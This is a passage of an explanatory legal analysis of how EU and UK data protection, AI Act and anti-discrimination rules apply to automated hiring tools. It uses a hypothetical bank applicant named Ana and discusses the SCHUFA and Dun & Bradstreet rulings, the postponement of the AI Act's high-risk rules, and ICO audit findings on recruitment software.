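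The bank can make such a decision only if it is necessary for entering into a contract, if national or EU law authorises it, or if Ana has explicitly consented. Consent is a poor basis in recruitment because an applicant may fear that she won't get the job if she refuses. The contract exception is more promising for employers. European data protection authorities have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to remove the irrelevant ones. A bank with 60 applications would find it harder to argue that it needs the software.

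Even when the contract or consent exception applies, Ana can ask for a person to intervene, and she can give her side and contest the result. The GDPR contains little detail on how that person should intervene. Under European guidelines, the person should have the authority and competence to change the decision. The experiments on human oversight suggest that this is necessary but not enough.

Employers can try to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve each rejection. The Court of Justice made this harder in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it made no decision, because lenders decided whom to lend to.

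The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's action counted as a decision. The borrower could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender often could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

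Rejected applicants are in much the same position, but the Court did not say how strongly an employer has to rely on a score. Suppose a recruiter looks at 500 applications with their scores. She interviews 12 of the 20 people who scored at least 4, and three of the other 480. She has rejected more than 99% of the low scorers, much as the lenders did. But an accurate score would rank weak applicants low, so she might have rejected nearly all of them without seeing it. The employer could test this by hiding the scores on a random sample of applications and checking whether her choices change.

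Who Ana can bring a claim against also depends on who controls her data. SCHUFA scored people for its own purposes, whereas many hiring vendors handle applicants' data only on the employer's instructions. In that case the employer is responsible for both the score and the rejection, so Ana's claim is against the bank. A vendor that keeps profiles for its own purposes, as the plaintiffs in *Kistler* say Eightfold does, would probably have its own duties under the GDPR, so she could send it an access request as well.

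### Explaining a score of 2.5

When a decision falls under Article 22, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk.

The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

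The bank could give Ana a good explanation in two sentences. It could say that her score came from comparing her degree, skills and past employers with the job, and that with a statistics degree she would have scored 4 and the recruiter would have read her application. She could not learn this from the cosine formula that some matching systems use. If the bank read only the top 20 applications, it would also have to tell her the lowest score among those 20, which it could do without identifying anyone else.

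The words "actually applied" should matter for tools that use language models, because the reasons these models give for their outputs are unreliable. An employer that copies those reasons into a letter may not have explained how the tool reached its result. To find out what affected the result, the employer would have to alter the application and score it again.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority. This is better for applicants than a rule like Colorado's, which only requires a company to say that it is withholding something, although Ana may have to wait a long time for an authority to decide.

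Her gains are limited in two ways. If the recruiter really assessed her application and the score played a minor part, Article 22 does not apply and the bank can probably refuse to explain the tool's logic. If her data are correct but the tool uses a bad criterion, she needs a different law to challenge it.

### What the AI Act already bans

The AI Act has prohibited certain uses of AI since February 2025. The one most relevant to applicants is inferring people's emotions in the workplace, which is allowed only for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, "workplace" includes recruitment, so a vendor may not sell an interview tool that rates applicants' excitement from their faces or voices.

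The ban covers only inferences from biometric data such as a face or voice, so it does not apply to software that infers mood from a written answer. Tools that predict personality from a video interview may also fall outside the ban, because the Act's preamble lists emotions such as excitement and shame but not traits such as conscientiousness. The ban probably would not cover Emotify, the test in the ACLU's California complaint, because it measures how well applicants read other people's emotions.

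A separate ban covers software that uses biometric data to deduce someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required vendors to design chatbots and AI interviewers so that people know they are dealing with software, unless that is obvious. None of these rules helps Ana, who uploaded a résumé and did not interact with a chatbot.

### What vendors and employers will owe

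The AI Act's main rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Unlike Colorado's law, the Act therefore covers advertising algorithms that determine which women see a vacancy. It also covers vendors outside the EU if they sell there, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

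A tool on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting files into folders. The exemption does not cover tools that profile people, which includes predicting their performance at work, so a match score will nearly always be high-risk. A plain knockout question probably falls outside the Act, because the preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

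From December 2027 a vendor will have to:

- identify the tool's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them throughout its life;
- use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias;
- write technical documentation and design the tool to keep logs;
- give employers instructions that include its accuracy and known risks;
- design it so that a person can understand, override or stop it.

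The Act lets vendors of recruitment tools check their own compliance, without requiring an outside body to approve the product before sale, so Europe has no equivalent of New York's independent auditor. Vendors give the documentation to regulators on request, but not to applicants.

The bank will have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell Ana that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about her. This duty applies even when a recruiter makes the final decision, so it should cover many applicants whose cases fall outside Article 22.

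Employers that are public bodies or private companies providing public services must also assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The assessment must describe who will be affected, what harm might result, and how people can complain. Barcelona's employment agency would have to do this assessment. Ana's bank would need one for software that scores borrowers, because the Act specifically covers credit scoring, but not for software that scores job applicants.

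The GDPR partly makes up for this odd result because it already requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation systematically evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. The bank should therefore have assessed its hiring tool before using it to score Ana. However, it does not have to publish the assessment, and Ana has no general right to read it.

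### A bias duty without a pass mark

The AI Act requires vendors to look for biases that could lead to discrimination "prohibited under Union law" and to document the metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory effects. It does not specify which fairness metric to use, so one vendor could report impact ratios and another true-positive rates. The Act has no four-fifths rule, though technical standards may eventually recommend some metrics.

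This seems right, given that the fairness metrics conflict, but it lets a vendor choose the metric that makes its system look fairest. Regulators will have to ask why the vendor chose that metric and how the system scored on the others.

Testing also requires data that many employers don't have. The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. The original AI Act allowed vendors of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to employers and to the vendors of other AI systems, and is already in force.

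A company may use the data only when strictly necessary, meaning that artificial or anonymous data would not suffice. It must protect the data, restrict access to them and delete them once it has corrected the bias. According to the law firm Cooley, legislators restored the strict-necessity test after the Commission had proposed a looser one. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the new permission does not oblige anyone to test for bias.

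One condition bars the company from giving "other parties" access to the sensitive data, which could hinder outside audits. The bank may know which applicants are disabled while the vendor has the model, and an outside auditor would normally want both. The text does not specify whether an auditor working on the bank's instructions counts as another party. FINDHR's monitoring protocol could avoid the problem.

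### When is a disadvantage justified?

The AI Act refers back to existing discrimination law, so whether a gap between groups is acceptable depends on that law. EU directives prohibit hiring discrimination based on sex, race or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. A practice with a disparate impact counts as indirect discrimination unless the employer can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

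Courts do not use a fixed ratio to identify a disadvantage. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. Among men, 77.4% met this requirement, compared with 68.9% of women, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought that the gap did not seem large enough, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted for a long time. An employer with thousands of applicants and a steady ratio of 0.90 may therefore still be at legal risk.

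In the earlier example, a tool rejects people with long career gaps and so excludes more women than men. The bank might say that it wants analysts with up-to-date skills, which is a legitimate aim. It would then need evidence that a long career gap indicates outdated skills. Even with that evidence, it would have to explain why it could not give applicants a short skills test, which would let through women who had kept their skills current. If such a test is practical, rejecting applicants for the gap is not necessary.

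An employer using the perfect predictor with a ratio of 0.50 would have a much better defence, because no alternative would identify qualified people more accurately. The employer must prove necessity, whereas under Title VII the applicants must identify a less discriminatory alternative.

To get that far, an applicant must present facts that suggest discrimination. Ana would struggle to do this because she does not know how other applicants fared. The Court considered a similar problem in *Meister* (2012). Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, applied twice for a software job in Germany and was rejected both times without an interview or a reason. The Court held that she had no right to see the successful applicant's file. But it added that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

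The Meister ruling gives employers only a modest reason to answer applicants' questions. Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected Meister's claim the following year. An applicant can request her data under the GDPR and use any unexplained refusal in a discrimination claim, but her own file will not show a pattern across applicants.

Public equality bodies may be able to find that pattern. Under the amended Article 77, they can ask the authority that supervises AI products for a vendor's documentation, and that authority must obtain it from the vendor or employer if necessary. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* have no comparable way to obtain Workday's bias tests. But EU law will not require most of the vendor documentation until the high-risk rules begin to apply.

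### Sixteen months, or longer

Those rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU legislators adopted the amendment on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July. It moves the start date for recruitment tools to 2 December 2027.

The European Union gives two main reasons in the amendment's preamble: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Standards matter because a vendor that follows an approved one is presumed to comply. Without one, a vendor has to work out for itself whether, say, a dataset of 2,000 past applicants, 12 of them deaf, is "sufficiently representative". It might spend a lot of money on an answer that a standard later contradicts.

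This is a reasonable argument for delaying the vendors' technical duties, but it is much less convincing for the employers' duties. The bank does not need a technical standard to tell Ana that software scored her or to keep its logs for six months, so legislators could have let those duties begin on time. A match score's purpose is clear enough for employers to judge whether the tool is high-risk, although they would have replied that they rely on the vendor to tell them.

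Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of a decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a person made the decision, so it would fill the gap that Article 22 leaves. On paper, it has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III and Article 86 is in a later chapter.

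Ana probably cannot use Article 86 yet, because it covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that makes recruitment tools high-risk has been postponed. Every tool in use today will also have been on the market before the new date. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to such tools only if their design changes significantly after that date, except for the outright bans, which apply regardless.

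The same article could make the 16-month delay much longer. A vendor that sells one copy of a tool in November 2027 can still sell that tool in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design has not changed. Two applicants rejected by different banks on the same day in 2029 could have different rights because one bank's software is older.

Vendors change their products often, and Workday's switch to a language model in part of HiredScore would probably have counted as a significant change. But the exemption gives vendors a reason not to fix old models. A vendor that discovers in 2028 that its old model penalises career gaps might find that redesigning the model would make it subject to the whole Act, while leaving it alone would not. The risk of a discrimination claim is a reason to fix the model, but only if someone can detect that it penalises those gaps.

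Public authorities get less leeway, because systems intended for them must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has changed the design. If Barcelona's matching platform counts as one of these systems, jobseekers there will eventually be protected from an old tool that a private employer could keep using.

Nobody read Ana's application, so Article 22 already covers her, and the delay harms her less than it harms an applicant whose recruiter looked at her score, read her résumé and then rejected her. That applicant has no clear right to learn what the score contributed to her rejection. For now, the bank does not have to tell her that she was scored, beyond the general notices that the GDPR requires.

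### The plan to change Article 22

The Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate bill in November 2025. It wanted to replace the Article 22 right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule allowing them under certain conditions, and to make the contract exception easier to use.

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, have resisted the first change. In March 2026, the digital rights group EDRi welcomed an early Council draft that seemed to leave the article's structure unchanged (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). According to the Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the compromise keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions.

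The second change remained in the spring drafts. Under a May text from the Council of the EU (2026), an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods work equally well, the employer should use the least intrusive one. The bank with 60 applications could then argue that it may let software reject people even though a recruiter could read every résumé in an afternoon. Ana would still have a right to human intervention afterwards, but she would be more likely to need it.

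Two other parts of the bill affect applicants. The Commission wanted to relax the duty to give notice when people can be expected to know already what happens to their data, but the May draft excluded employment from this exemption. The Commission also wanted to treat access requests as abusive if people made them for purposes other than protecting their data, which could have hurt applicants looking for evidence of discrimination. The May draft dropped this wording and required the employer to demonstrate an abusive intention, but it gave an intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as an example. An employer facing a lawsuit might try to interpret that phrase broadly.

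Access requests, which Uber drivers have used to defend their rights at work, may be at risk. A European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights, according to the German news site netzpolitik.org (*Digitaler Omnibus*).

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February and then negotiate with the Council. White's account of the agreement, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, does not mention Article 22. The current Article 22 applies until the negotiations end.

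### The British version

If Ana had applied to a bank in Leeds, she would have similar rights to notice, access and correction, because the UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. But Parliament changed the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The relevant parts took effect in February 2026, according to Maxwell in *You're Hired*.

The UK used to prohibit significant automated decisions unless an exception applied, as the EU does, but now generally allows them. An employer can rely on its "legitimate interests", meaning a business need that the applicant's interests do not outweigh, without showing that the decision was necessary for a contract. The stricter approach still applies to decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Wiggin, a law firm, reports that the ICO considers legitimate interests a better basis than consent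 in recruitment.

In return, the employer must give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Unlike Colorado's law, these safeguards include no exemption for reviews that are commercially unreasonable. An employer that automatically rejects 9,900 people must therefore give all of them the chance of a review, although most will never ask for one.

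The Act also defines "solely automated" as having no meaningful human involvement, so an employer cannot avoid the rules on such decisions by having someone click "reject" without looking. British courts may take *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* into account but are not bound by them, because both rulings came after Brexit. A British applicant whose recruiter relied heavily on a score would have to argue that the recruiter's involvement was not meaningful.

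The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk rules. Its Equality Act 2010, much like EU law, requires a practice that disadvantages a group to be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Tribunals can likewise shift the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant has presented enough evidence.

### What the ICO found

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has looked at both vendors and employers. Between August 2023 and May 2024 it audited companies that supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates, and it published the results in November 2024. The companies had agreed to take part, so those with worse practices may have chosen not to.

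Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' sex or ethnicity from their names or applications, often without their knowledge. The ICO warned that such guesses were not accurate enough for monitoring bias. New York City's rules forbid using them in bias audits.

Some vendors had collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building databases of potential candidates without their knowledge. Some had wrongly classed themselves as companies that only process data for employers, which would lead applicants to ask the wrong company for their data. The ICO also rejected the idea that a tool is accurate enough if it does better than chance.

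The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part, though this does not mean they fixed their tools. The ICO found problems that applicants could not have seen. For example, a rejected candidate could not have discovered that a vendor had guessed her ethnicity unless she knew which vendor to ask.

When the ICO examined employers in March 2026, its main finding was that many were probably making solely automated decisions and seemed to lack some of the safeguards that should apply. DLA Piper (2026) adds that many employers do not acknowledge making such decisions. This is a serious problem for the new British law, because an employer that believes its recruiters make the decisions will not tell applicants that they can ask for a review.

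The ICO also told employers to involve people consistently for all candidates at the same stage of hiring. In its case study, managers only glanced at candidates marked red. The company could either have people read every candidate's answers or accept that the red rejections are automated and provide the safeguards. The second option is cheaper and honest about the automation, but applicants must request a review themselves.

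The ICO published draft guidance on automated decisions with the report and said it would update its recruitment guidance later in 2026. It has promised to hold employers to account, and DLA Piper reads the report as a sign that enforcement may follow. To learn how applicants are treated at companies that did not volunteer, the ICO would have to use its legal powers to demand those companies' records.
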